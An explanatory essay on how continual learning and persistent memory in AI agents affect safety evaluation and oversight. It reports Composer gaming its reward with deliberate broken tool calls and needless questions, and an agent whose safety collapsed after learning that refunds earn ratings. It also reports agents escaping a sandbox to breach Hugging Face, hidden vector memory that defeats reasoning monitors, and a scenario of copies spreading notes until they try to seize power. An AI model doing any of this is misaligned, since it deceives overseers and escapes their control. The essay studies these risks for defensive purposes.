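Fallah and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to resist manipulation. They gave it instructions containing several complicated rules, and a second model, playing the user, tried over several turns to make it break them. Before this training, the attacker reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with the rules from 54.3% to 27.2%. The attacker kept adapting as Qwen3-8B improved.

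The model worked through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and the researchers saved a copy of it after each group. They compared self-distillation with two standard reinforcement learning methods and with a version of the model that learned only from examples in its context.

| Method | Compliance on groups not yet seen | Loss on earlier groups | Final compliance on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
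| No learning | not measured | not measured | 27.2% |
| Examples in context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

The final column includes scenarios the model had already trained on, so the 61.2% is a better guide to new situations. It is still more than twice the score for examples in context. With REINFORCE++, performance improved as the system kept and reused attempts for longer, up to 25 updates, but became unstable at 50. Self-distillation remained stable at 50.

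These results are good evidence that a small model can learn quickly from its own work through weight changes. They are weaker evidence against learning from notes, because the model is so small. The researchers measured forgetting only within the 100 scenarios, so the results don't show whether the model lost other skills or became less safe elsewhere. Learning did make the agent follow its rules more reliably on the task itself, where the reward measured rule-following.

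### Weights that change while the model reads

In test-time training, a model takes some training steps on its input before it answers. Given a long contract, for instance, it could train to predict each next token. Nobody has to score its predictions, because the contract already contains the right answers.

Some architectures build such learning into the network. They include a memory made of fast weights, which are numbers that work like ordinary weights but change as the model reads. A simple rule for updating them is

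new *M* = *M* + *β*(*v* − *Mk*)*k*ᵀ,

where *M* is the table of fast weights, *k* is a vector that serves as a label, and *v* is the vector to store under that label. *Mk* is what the memory currently returns for the label, so *v* − *Mk* is its error. If *k* has length one and *β* is 0.5, each update halves the error. Gated DeltaNet, the component that raises Kimi-K3's opaque serial depth, uses a rule of this kind.

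Fast weights normally disappear with the context, so every new session starts from the tested model. If the software saved them for later sessions, they would become a lasting memory that people couldn't read. Nested Learning, a 2025 design from Google researchers, makes the distinction between temporary and lasting memory less clear by giving a model several blocks of memory, some of which change quickly and others slowly.

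### What developers have deployed

The best-documented commercial example is Composer, Cursor's coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the company can release a new version every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and tests the result. If the tests show no significant decline, the new version replaces the old one.

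Cursor compared versions on real users and found modest gains. The agent's edits stayed in customers' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor had earlier used the method on its code-completion model. ZenML, which documents how companies run language models, reports that releasing a version of that model and collecting enough data for the next training step took only 1.5 to 2 hours.

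Trajectory, a startup, sells continual learning to other companies. According to Инк, customers connect an open model to their own product, and the platform retrains the model on feedback about its work. Harvey uses the platform to teach a model the details of contract analysis. MediaPost reports that Trajectory retrains its models weekly and aims to update them hourly or after every interaction. Trajectory's chief executive says in Pulse 2.0's *Trajectory Raises $15 Million To Build A Platform For Continual Learning* that some customers' systems are already in production.

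When a model is updated faster, more feedback arrives after it has already changed. AI Engineer, a conference site, describes how Trajectory has extended self-distillation to learn from this late feedback. Trajectory's founders argue that their approach is much safer than autonomous self-improvement because people keep control of the training. But those people work for the customer or the platform, and the company that built and tested the original model may never see the updated version.

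Leading general-purpose agents apparently do not yet update their weights in response to use. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe memory features as widely used, but such weight updates as still under active research.

Some of that research removes the usual training procedure. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November experiment in which a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights directly. It could see graded answers to practice problems and test an edit by running itself up to 20 times. In the eight main sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but one of the others made no significant difference. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. Each session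 started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and nobody had independently replicated the result by late November. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way.

### Why test results expire

If a company updates its agent every night and a full evaluation takes 14 days, the evaluated version will be 14 updates old when the results arrive. It would be 67 updates old if the company updated the agent every five hours, and 336 if it did so every hour. If 1,000 customers each had an agent that learned separately every night, the company would have produced 14,000 new versions during the evaluation.

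Old test results can still be accurate if the updates change little that matters, but small changes can add up without any single test detecting them. Suppose each nightly update makes an agent 0.05 percentage points more likely to carry out a harmful request. If the rate starts at 2%, a test with 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.4 points, which is far too large to reveal one update's effect. After a year, the rate has risen by about 18 points. A developer that compared each version only with the previous one could approve all 365 updates, so it also needs to compare new versions with the original.

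The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the plausible example of CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant. Before release, CodeBot has limited ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. It then spends months helping security researchers with legitimate work and learns a great deal about exploitation. The original finding about its limited ability is no longer true, even though nobody attacked CodeBot or trained it to exploit vulnerabilities.

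Repeating the same tests more often can also make their results less reliable. If the agent learns from the test questions or results, it may get better at the tests without becoming safer. Even if the agent never learns from them directly, a developer that keeps rejecting versions that fail will select for versions that pass, even if they are no safer. Developers should therefore keep some questions out of both training and the choice of versions.

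Monitors can go out of date too. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers set up monitors using the released version of a model. As the agent learns, a monitor may raise alarms about things the agent now does correctly and miss new kinds of failure.

Some checks need less revision. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether related inputs get related answers. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and night, even if the laws have changed since the test was written. The talk also recommends classifiers that run during use, including probes on activations that take little compute, but expresses doubt that any of these methods would be enough.

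Researchers could also check whether the internal mechanism behind a safe behaviour has survived. If they knew which features made a model refuse dangerous requests, they could inspect those features after every update and perhaps notice a problem before the model's behaviour changed. The Oxford initiative favours this approach but acknowledges that current interpretability methods depend on the model staying fixed. Even if the original mechanism survived, an agent might learn a way around it.

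### The argument for evaluating trajectories

Pacchiardi and colleagues think that evaluators should study how a learning system's behaviour could develop, and not only how it behaves on the day of release. They distinguish three levels of continual learning:

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| In-context (CL1) | The text in the model's context | Until the session ends |
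| Storage-based (CL2) | Notes, files or other external memory | Across sessions |
| Parameter-based (CL3) | The model's weights or the agent's structure | Across sessions |

A system may combine all three. The definition covers only learning that happens continuously and automatically, so an ordinary new release doesn't count. Cursor's five-hour cycle is a borderline case, because the learning is nearly continuous but the company still tests and releases each version.

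They describe the system by a state, *z*, which includes its context, memories and weights. Its response to an input *x* comes from the probability distribution

*p*(response | *z*, *x*).

If a system's weights are frozen, testers can learn about every copy by varying the inputs. In a learning system, experience changes the weights, and the system's actions affect what it experiences next. Two copies of the same agent can therefore develop differently if, for example, one has a careless user in its first week.

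Testing every copy after every update would be impossible for a general-purpose agent with many users. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running copies of the agent in sandboxes before release, on long series of realistic tasks with simulated users, some of them hostile. At intervals, evaluators would switch off learning and measure each copy's abilities and tendencies. They would then use the records to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy is likely to change, so that someone could intervene before the copy becomes dangerous.

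Long-range prediction could fail if learning is chaotic, as the weather is, so that tiny differences between copies of an agent grow rapidly. A difference that doubles with each nightly update becomes about 1,000 times as large in ten nights. If each update halves the difference instead, it shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size over the same period, and long-range prediction becomes much easier.

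The other danger is that the system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, only some of which appear in the sandbox. If evaluators run 300 independent trials and none ends badly, the true rate of bad outcomes could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 1,000 of 100,000 deployed copies would be dangerous. Real users might also lead agents into situations that simulated users never create.

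Pacchiardi and colleagues don't claim to have found either problem in today's agents. They argue partly from analogies with physical systems and simpler neural networks, and call for experiments to find out how common these problems are. They also suggest designing agents whose learning is easier to predict, for example by using updates that make small differences shrink, or by limiting how much experience an agent can accumulate before the next test. An automatic stop could pause or reverse learning when the predictions become unreliable.

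Their proposal seems right for agents that learn separately for each user. For a product like Composer, where everyone receives the same weights, testing each version may be more practical if the tests are quick enough and cover more than coding ability.

### How the job can change the agent

Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and add ones that reinforce good behaviour. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares learning during deployment to another stage of training that nobody has selected with alignment in mind. An agent that sells insurance might learn to manipulate people, as a salesperson on commission can.

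Cursor's Composer twice learned to exploit flaws in its rewards. Cursor originally left invalid tool calls out of the training data, so Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid a negative reward. Later, it learned to ask users questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed the resulting fall in edits and changed the reward. They expect the rate of edits would otherwise have dropped sharply.

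Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when the product fails them. That is plausible for broken tool calls and needless questions, but much less convincing for harms that users can't see. If a model is rewarded when its code stays in a project, it is also rewarded for code with a hidden security flaw until somebody finds the flaw.

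User satisfaction is an even worse guide when a request could harm someone else. The Oxford initiative describes how training on it might make an agent refuse less often. Most people who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons, so an agent trained to satisfy them learns to comply. The few with bad intentions are also satisfied when it complies, and their victims don't give feedback, so the reward doesn't teach the agent to tell the two groups apart.

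Experiments show that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on a narrow task can change a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. In a 2025 study, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the training examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. The model evidently learned from the apparent intention behind the examples as well as from the code itself.

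Pacchiardi and colleagues cite this study along with a less harmful case, in which rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* adds an example from the researcher Jack Morris. He trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on a small collection of web text, and it began to behave like a model that had only been pretrained. The talk also cites earlier research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened safety training.

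These experiments show the harm that weight changes can do, but they don't predict what will happen in deployment. Betley and colleagues deliberately trained on bad behaviour, whereas most real work is benign and a developer can mix in safer examples. The results with harmless data are more relevant to deployment, because they show that a developer can't protect a model just by removing obviously bad examples. Fallah and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than other fine-tuning, perhaps because it changes fewer weights.

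Learning could also make an agent's reasoning about its goals more consequential. An agent told to be both helpful and harmless may find that the two conflict and decide which should come first. That decision disappears if nothing from the session is kept, but if the agent trains on its own conclusions, it may apply the new priority everywhere. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as plausible but notes that other researchers disagree about whether reflection would trigger such changes.

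### Knowledge that developers left out

Some developers filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that a model never learns it. A 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues found that this was the strongest defence against people who later fine-tune a model for harmful purposes. An agent that keeps learning during deployment could acquire the missing knowledge, including information about the safeguards placed on the agent.

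A model with fixed weights can also read dangerous information in its context, but it can absorb and combine only a limited amount there. An agent whose weights change could build up expertise from many sessions. A developer could filter what the agent learns during use, but harmful material spread over many sessions is harder to recognise than a dataset submitted all at once.

Filtering would still have some value, because what a model learns early in training may shape its later tendencies. Developers could also switch off learning for sensitive subjects. This is easier when agents learn through text, because a filter can check what the agent has retained.

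### Bounded updates and repeated character training

The main reply to these concerns is that developers can limit an agent's drift. They can restrict how far its weights move, skip updates based on outputs that a monitor has rejected, and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. Skipping those updates prevents the agent from learning from misbehaviour that the monitor detects, but not from misbehaviour that it misses. Developers must also keep the monitor's scores out of the reward, or training will teach the agent to satisfy the monitor.

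Deciding what distance to measure is harder. The number of changed weights is a poor measure. In another experiment that The Rio Times describes, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights in a small model and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. A limit on how much behaviour changes would be more meaningful, but a model could behave much like the original on average and very differently in one rare and dangerous situation. Developers would therefore need separate limits for the behaviours that matter most.

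Developers could also keep teaching the agent good behaviour. Character training reinforces the values and manner developers want a model to have, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests repeating a small amount of it every day before releasing the updated agent. The paper expresses cautious optimism that better character training will withstand a good deal of later fine-tuning. Continual learning might even help, because a developer could correct a newly discovered fault within days.

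*What happens after we solve continual learning?* argues instead that alignment training is too large and expensive to repeat constantly. Both views could be correct, since a short daily refresher might preserve good behaviour that took months to instil. But a refresher can correct only the faults that appear during its tasks. To test whether daily refreshers preserve good behaviour, researchers could have two copies of an agent do the same work for six months, give one daily character training, and compare both with the original on questions that neither had seen.

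According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, companies are fairly unlikely to give the public access to agents whose updates are unlimited and unreadable. They might keep such agents for their own research and release tested snapshots. This would protect customers but leave the least predictable agents inside AI companies, where outsiders have the least opportunity to examine them.

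### Forecasts of continual learning

Forecasters differ partly because they mean different things by continual learning. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, a fictional company updates its leading model's weights every day from January 2027. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026, but on 7 January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that it had not reached the leading models at scale and was "pretty far by AI timelines".

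Within three months of the Oxford forecast, Cursor described a live product that could receive new weights several times a day. By November, Trajectory had opened its platform to the public. Frequent learning from real use arrived sooner than the forecast might have led readers to expect, though in specialised products and with people controlling the releases. The forecast still appears correct about leading general-purpose models, since no company has announced one that learns continuously from its users by changing its weights.

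Douglas's prediction had not clearly come true by late November 2026. Cursor's gains were small, Fallah and colleagues tested a small model on 100 scenarios, and researchers had not settled whether a model can continually learn even simple facts by updating its weights. The date forecast in *AI 2027* had not yet arrived. Outsiders might not know whether that forecast was right, because a company could already be doing something similar internally without announcing it.

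Forecasts about continual learning would be easier to judge if they specified a test. An agent might count as a successful continual learner if, after six months in an unfamiliar job, it outperformed both its original version and a fixed-weight copy that had kept good notes. It should also do no worse than the original on a broad set of older tasks. Passing would show that the learning was useful and lasting, but checking that the agent was still safe would require a separate test.

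## Long-lived agents with accumulated memory

An agent that had fixed weights but kept good notes would also change over those six months, because a note it saved in March could alter what it did in August. The form of the memory largely determines how well overseers can follow such changes.

### Four kinds of memory

| Kind of memory | What an overseer can read | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text notes | Everything the agent will see | Common in coding agents and assistants |
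| Searchable records | Each record, though not always why the software chose it | Common |
| Compressed activations of a known text | The original text, if somebody kept it | Research |
| Vectors the agent reads and writes without tokens | Nothing directly | No leading agent is known to have it |

Text notes are the simplest form of memory. The harness loads the whole notes file into each new session or, if the file is too long, loads only an index and lets the agent request specific entries.

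Searchable records suit larger collections. After each task, the software saves a transcript or summary and computes an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. When a new task arrives, the software computes a vector for that too, and typically ranks the old records by

similarity = (*q* · *m*) / (length of *q* × length of *m*),

where *q* is the vector for the new task and *m* the vector for a record. A score near 1 means that the two vectors point in almost the same direction. The software then puts the best few records into the context as text. Overseers can read what the agent received, but the wording may not explain why those records ranked highest. Some agents save mainly the episodes that earned good feedback, a design that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines. Past approval then determines which examples the agent consults.

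Compressed activations are harder to read. As a model processes a text, its layers store vectors for each token to use when processing later tokens, and this cache grows in proportion to the text. *Cartridges* (2025) replaces it with a much smaller one. According to *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025), the software splits the text into chunks and has the model quiz itself about them in practice conversations. It then creates a small cache of fixed size, freezes the model, and adjusts the numbers in the cache until the model can predict those conversations without the text. The software can load several of these caches together, as if the model had just read all the documents. The developers found that these small caches worked better than storing the text in a LoRA adapter, and suggested long-term memory for chatbots as a future use. *Still* (2026) aims to compress the original cache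 in a single pass through a network.

Nobody can read a Cartridge's numbers directly, but people know which text it represents, so they can ask the model the same questions with the Cartridge and with the text, then compare the answers. This check only works if somebody kept the text, and matching answers to a few questions don't prove that the Cartridge contains nothing beyond the text.

If an agent's memory stored vectors instead of text, the model would save some of its activations and retrieve them later from inside the network, so the harness would have no tool call to record. There might also be no original text to compare a saved vector with, because the vector could hold part of a plan that the agent had never put into words.

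### Why hidden reasoning could become unlimited

An agent with such a memory could stop in the middle of a calculation, save its vectors and resume in another session without writing anything readable. In the earlier example of a 100-layer model, each session could add 400,000 steps, so 50 linked sessions would allow a chain of 20 million steps. Nothing in the design would limit the number of sessions, so *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the opaque serial depth of a system with persistent black-box memory as unbounded. In a standard Transformer, by contrast, doubling the length of the text adds only about one step per layer.

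Text notes also carry work from one session to the next, but they break the hidden chain because Redwood Research's rules count ordinary written tokens as readable. A Cartridge made from a known document is less worrying than an unconstrained store of vectors, because it stands in for a cache that the model could compute from the document in one pass. It would lose that advantage if developers trained it to store whatever helped with later tasks.

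In practice, errors might build up and spoil a very long chain. But *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is right that overseers might no longer be able to rely on CoT monitors for such an agent, since its hardest reasoning could happen entirely between memories.

### What ordinary notes do to behaviour

Text memory can also make an agent less safe, even when nobody has tampered with the memory. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, three rounds of practice on ordinary software problems. After each round, the agent summarised the strategies that had worked. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. Adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised its success rate on the harmful requests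 from 0.6% to 20.6%.

The weights were the same throughout, so the added text must have caused the change. But the agent without strategies was given no other text in their place, so the comparison can't separate the effect of particular lessons from that of filling the context with coding advice. A context full of such advice might make any request look like another coding problem.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions and their ratings, then a new request. In one medical case, the agent had learned that reassurance pleased patients, so it told someone who had been shot to take deep breaths. The seven models they tested acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memory. Telling the models to treat memories as references,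 not rules, reduced the average to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the histories to encourage such mistakes, so the results measure how strongly a misleading history can affect a model, not how often real work would produce such a history.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of a user's personality, such as impatience or a dislike of spending money, and tested them on professional tasks where those traits were irrelevant. The control was neutral memories, which is a better comparison than no memories. Across 105 scenarios, the models chose worse tool settings in 38% to 83% of cases with the personality memories, depending on the model, and in 5% to 12% with the neutral ones. The content of the memories clearly mattered. However, the researchers had repeatedly refined the scenarios to bring out the effect, so these rates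 are probably much higher than an ordinary user would see.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of personal assistants that started out identical. Only one assistant in each pair could learn from its tasks by changing its standing instructions, memory handling or tools. For example, an assistant might learn to combine a user's calendar, email and insurance records before a medical appointment, and later do the same when an employer asked a simple question.

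The assistants that could learn completed 47.2% of the 720 final tasks, compared with 35.7% for the others. They also failed 316 of the safety tests while the others failed none, but this contrast is misleading because the researchers had searched for versions of the tasks on which the learning assistant failed and its twin stayed safe. Over all 3,435 versions they tried, the learning assistants failed 32.2% of the time and the others 24.3%. This gap of about eight points is a better guide to the effect of learning, although it still comes from tasks designed to expose failures.

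Assistants that had changed how they handled memory failed 37.1% of the final safety tests, often because an update had kept information but dropped the circumstances in which it applied. Repeated summarising can also remove those circumstances. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a mild preference can grow stronger each time an agent rewrites it. "Prefers trains for short trips" might become "prefers trains", and eventually "never book flights".

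*Drift No More?* (2025) also offers some evidence against steady decline. It measured how far models moved from a user's original instructions during long conversations. The drift levelled off, and simple reminders of the goal reduced it. But those experiments covered only single conversations, and an agent that saves its mistakes can bring them into the next one.

The experiments are good evidence that readable memory can change what an agent does. They give much less evidence of how large the change would be in practice, because the researchers mostly built or selected their cases to produce such a change. None of the experiments followed a leading agent through months of real work.

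### Why tests can't easily supply months of history

A single event can change an agent's later behaviour abruptly. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B, and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. It behaved stably until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to its logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. A developer who tested the agent for only 50 rounds would have seen only stable behaviour. This was one simulation with few test requests, so it shows that a sudden change is possible but not that it is typical.

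Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, by Alex Mallen, points out that testers couldn't easily reproduce the long chain of causes behind an agent's real memory. Suppose an agent orders supplies for a hospital. After a late delivery in February, it saves a note about ordering early. Because of that note, the storeroom overflows in May, so the agent rewrites the note, and the new version affects which suppliers it tries in June. The notes that remain have survived months of use, while the agent has discarded or replaced others. Testers could invent enough notes to match the size of a real memory, but those notes wouldn't have gone through this selection.

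The number of possible histories is also enormous. If an agent decides after each of 100 tasks whether to save a lesson, it could end up with any of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of notes. Most differences between these combinations wouldn't matter, but testers don't know in advance which would.

The agent might also need a realistic history so that it doesn't recognise the test. An agent with a year of detailed records could notice that a staged emergency involved a supplier it had never dealt with, or a project it had already finished. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises a similar problem for testing AI monitors that have long memories.

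Developers could instead test copies of real agents at regular intervals. If the memory is text and the weights are fixed, they can load an agent's memory files into the original model and reproduce its state on that day. Testing how the agent will behave next month would be much harder, because the notes it will have by then don't exist yet. Regular testing would also take considerable resources if many customers' agents had separate memories.

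Companies may therefore test the model without deployment memory and hope that the results still hold once it accumulates memory. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is cautiously optimistic that this will be good enough for agents with bounded, text-based updates. The experiments give some reason to doubt it, because in the 40 cases that Shao and colleagues wrote, the models always behaved safely without memory, so this test would have missed every failure.

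### When an agent saves its conclusions about values

The agents discussed so far had mostly picked up bad habits. A larger worry is that an agent might change its goals. One way this could happen is that an agent reflects on its values and saves its conclusion, which later sessions treat as settled.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "value systematization" for the process in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. People do this too. For example, someone with ordinary moral beliefs may become a utilitarian who cares mainly about total welfare. The result can be good, such as greater concern for animals, or terrible, such as a belief that killing everyone would be justified because it would end suffering.

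An agent could reflect on its values for reasons other than conflicts between its instructions. It might face a situation in which nobody knows what people would want. Its developer might encourage reflection. Anthropic, for example, writes in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will examine its values and find that it endorses them. New beliefs about the world could also have moral consequences. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for instance, concluded that personal identity consists only of psychological continuity, and argued that it therefore makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to other people's.

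If an agent saves a conclusion, it can build on it in later reflection. But an agent could think hard about how to do a task without questioning whether to follow instructions. Even if it did question them, good character training might lead it back to its original values.

In the closest experiment, which was small, *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) placed 25 agents, all based on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world with little water. Each agent had a fixed profile of its original values and a second profile that it could edit. Each agent also scored every new memory for importance. When the scores reached a set total, the agent reviewed its memories and both profiles and decided whether it had changed.

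| Threshold for reflection | Agents that revised their profile, out of 25 | Average time of first revision, in a 40-step run |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | Step 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 | Step 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 | Step 35.0 |

More frequent reflection led to more revisions, but most agents made none. In nine longer runs, the agents added 111 moral rules to their profiles, 27 of them about avoiding self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." These additions look harmless, and even agents that started with ruthless profiles sometimes added rules that protected others.

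The researchers caution that a change in stated values doesn't show a change in conduct. Showing the agents an old and a current profile may also have suggested to them that they should have changed. Many agents died before they could reflect, and the study used one model and only a few runs. It shows that agents will sometimes rewrite their stated values when invited to, but not that they will adopt a dangerous goal on their own and act on it.

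### How values might spread between copies

Many copies of an agent may soon share one memory, because it would be wasteful for each copy to learn the same lesson separately. Coding agents working on the same project already sometimes share an instruction file. If one copy acquired an unusual value, that value could spread to others through the shared memory.

Mallen argues that dangerous values would have an advantage in this process. A copy that wants to influence the future has a reason to make later copies share its values, while a copy that cares only about finishing its current task does not. Over time, the memory would tend to fill with the values of copies that seek lasting influence, even if those copies were rare at first. Mallen thinks many such values are dangerous because an agent with more power can pursue them better.

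In his example, an AI system dislikes something about how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does nothing important about this, but occasionally saves a prominent note in a memory that people can't read. Later copies find the note and become more concerned. Eventually they are concerned enough to try to take power from the developer, although tests before release had found nothing wrong.

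Whether a value spreads depends on how many new copies adopt it and pass it on. If each copy that holds the value leads to an average of 1.2 copies that hold it in the next round, ten copies become about 2,400 after 30 rounds. If the average is 0.8, the value almost certainly disappears. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real average for any dangerous value. The average could also change as developers notice a problem and remove notes.

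Some evidence suggests that memory can transmit values and habits. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found that harmful goals could pass between sessions through memory in all 11 models tested, though they had planted the misalignment themselves. In *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026), agents guided by a biased grader saved their experiences in a shared store. A preference for long answers spread to later agents that used the store, but a bias towards authority did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. This was a small study by an independent researcher, and a preference for long answers is very different from a desire for influence. But it does suggest that whether a habit spreads depends on the habit, so evidence about one may not apply to another.

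Mallen himself calls the risk speculative, since nobody has seen a clear example or knows what form future memories will take. A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that reinforcement learning already selects strongly for whatever earns reward, so if it hasn't produced an agent that seeks power, the weaker selection among text notes probably won't either. The commenter thinks shared memory is more likely to spread faults that developers have already seen in training, such as careless work and reward hacking.

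The commenter also expects notes that help quickly to displace notes that serve a long plan. A note that helps on one-day tasks can be shown to work 365 times a year, but a note whose benefits take six months to appear can be shown to work only twice. They also think it would be very hard to find any text that turned a current model into a schemer, because the model's fixed weights still determine how it responds to what it reads.

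A defender of Mallen's argument replied that an agent's work has more lasting effects in deployment than in training, where almost nothing it does matters after the exercise ends. An agent that spends months on a real project has more reason to think about whether its later copies will continue the work in the same way. An ambitious project could also give it long-term aims it didn't have at release. The commenter accepted that long-term thinking is more natural in deployment, but still didn't expect it to produce scheming through text notes.

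For current models with text memory, the commenter's argument seems stronger. The faults in the experiments with ordinary notes were mostly bad shortcuts, such as granting refunds to get high ratings, as the commenter predicted. Mallen's argument is more worrying if many copies share a memory that nobody can read. People would then be less likely to notice a bad value while it was still rare, and they could infer little from today's text notes about how fast it might spread.

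### What overseers gain from readable memory

Readable memory can also show overseers what an agent believed before a task and where it got the idea, whereas a chain of thought covers only its thinking during that task. In the refund case, the researchers could trace the collapse to one episode because they had a log of what the agent had experienced and concluded. Without the log, they would have known only that the agent had started giving away money.

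An agent with detailed memories could also explain its past actions better. Developers often remove a model's reasoning from its context once it has answered, and they may cut the early part of a long session to save space. If someone later asks why the agent deleted a file, it may have to guess. With a record of what it knew at the time, an honest agent could answer more accurately. One reader of *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that an agent's choice of what to remember might be a better sign of its real priorities than its answers are.

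Notes can be wrong or incomplete, however, just as a written chain of thought can omit the real reason for an answer. An agent might save a flattering account of a failure, or learn something from an episode without writing it down. Researchers would need to test whether notes are faithful. This is easy to try with text, by changing or removing a note and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as expected.

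The chain of thought can also reveal when a memory is misleading an agent. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues built a monitor that read the reasoning of Kimi K2.5, one of the models in their study. It caught 88.9% of the harmful outputs from assistants that had changed how they handled memory, but only 54.8% from those that had changed their tools. The test set contained only 79 harmful outputs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference makes sense. An agent has to read and apply a memory in its context, whereas a tool's fault can be in code that the agent doesn't look at again, so the agent's reasoning can look innocent even when the tool does harm.

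Overseers can undo a change that came through text memory, but only if they remove all the text that carries it. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers changed an agent's description of itself, let it accumulate 50 memories, and then restored the old description. In one run, its responses still differed from the original agent's almost as much as they had before the reversal. The leftover memories may have preserved the change, or they may only have shifted the topics it wrote about. Clearing the memories too would have given the model exactly the same input as the original agent.

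Text is easy to handle, which also creates a risk. If everything an agent has learned is in files, someone, or the agent itself, could copy those files to another computer and start a new agent with the same knowledge and personality. Files containing 500,000 tokens take up about two megabytes, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, a million times as much. The writer Egg Syntax has described how personalities might spread this way without anyone stealing a model's weights.

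The copied files would still need a capable model to run them, and a different model might interpret them differently. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says that text may be more dangerous than learning through weights in that it can be copied this way, but ranks this below the risk of values spreading through a shared memory that people can't read. That ranking seems right, since overseers can search for a copied text file and read it if they find it.

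## How oversight would have to change

Searching a file for a bad note works only if the agent stores what it learns as text. Other control measures rest on similar assumptions. Developers have also been able to make the last changes to a model, because they finish its safety training and tests before release and the weights then stay fixed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning would remove it. Safety work that now ends at release would have to continue for as long as the agent kept learning. If reasoning also moved into vectors, overseers would have less evidence to work with.

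### If nobody can read the reasoning

OpenAI's researchers think that reading the chain of thought is not enough and that overseers must also analyse actions, results and the network's internal processes, according to Инк. Actions are the easiest of these to record, and sometimes they are already all that overseers can read. Financial Express reports that some of GPT-6 Astra's successful simulated attacks at its highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no written reasoning.

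A log of actions shows what an agent did, but often not why, and by the time an action looks suspicious the damage may have started. Alarms also take longer to check when the reviewer can't read the agent's reasoning. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day and the monitor wrongly flags ten of them (0.5%). If the reviewer can read why the agent made each call and clear it in two minutes, all ten take 20 minutes. If working out the purpose from the code takes 20 minutes per call, they take more than three hours. The company could save time by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then miss more real problems.

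A model's activations can add evidence about what is happening inside it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI now combines them with other evidence. OpenAI's system runs probes on the activations, reviewer models examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and other agents can investigate the full transcript. The system alerts a person if something seems to need intervention.

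OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through this system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, when a model in training reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later. The September case is better evidence because OpenAI had expanded the system after the July incident and knew what the replay contained. But the reviewer models could presumably read written reasoning in both cases, so neither result shows how well the probes would do alone. The probes may also miss misbehavior that the agent's developers didn't anticipate.

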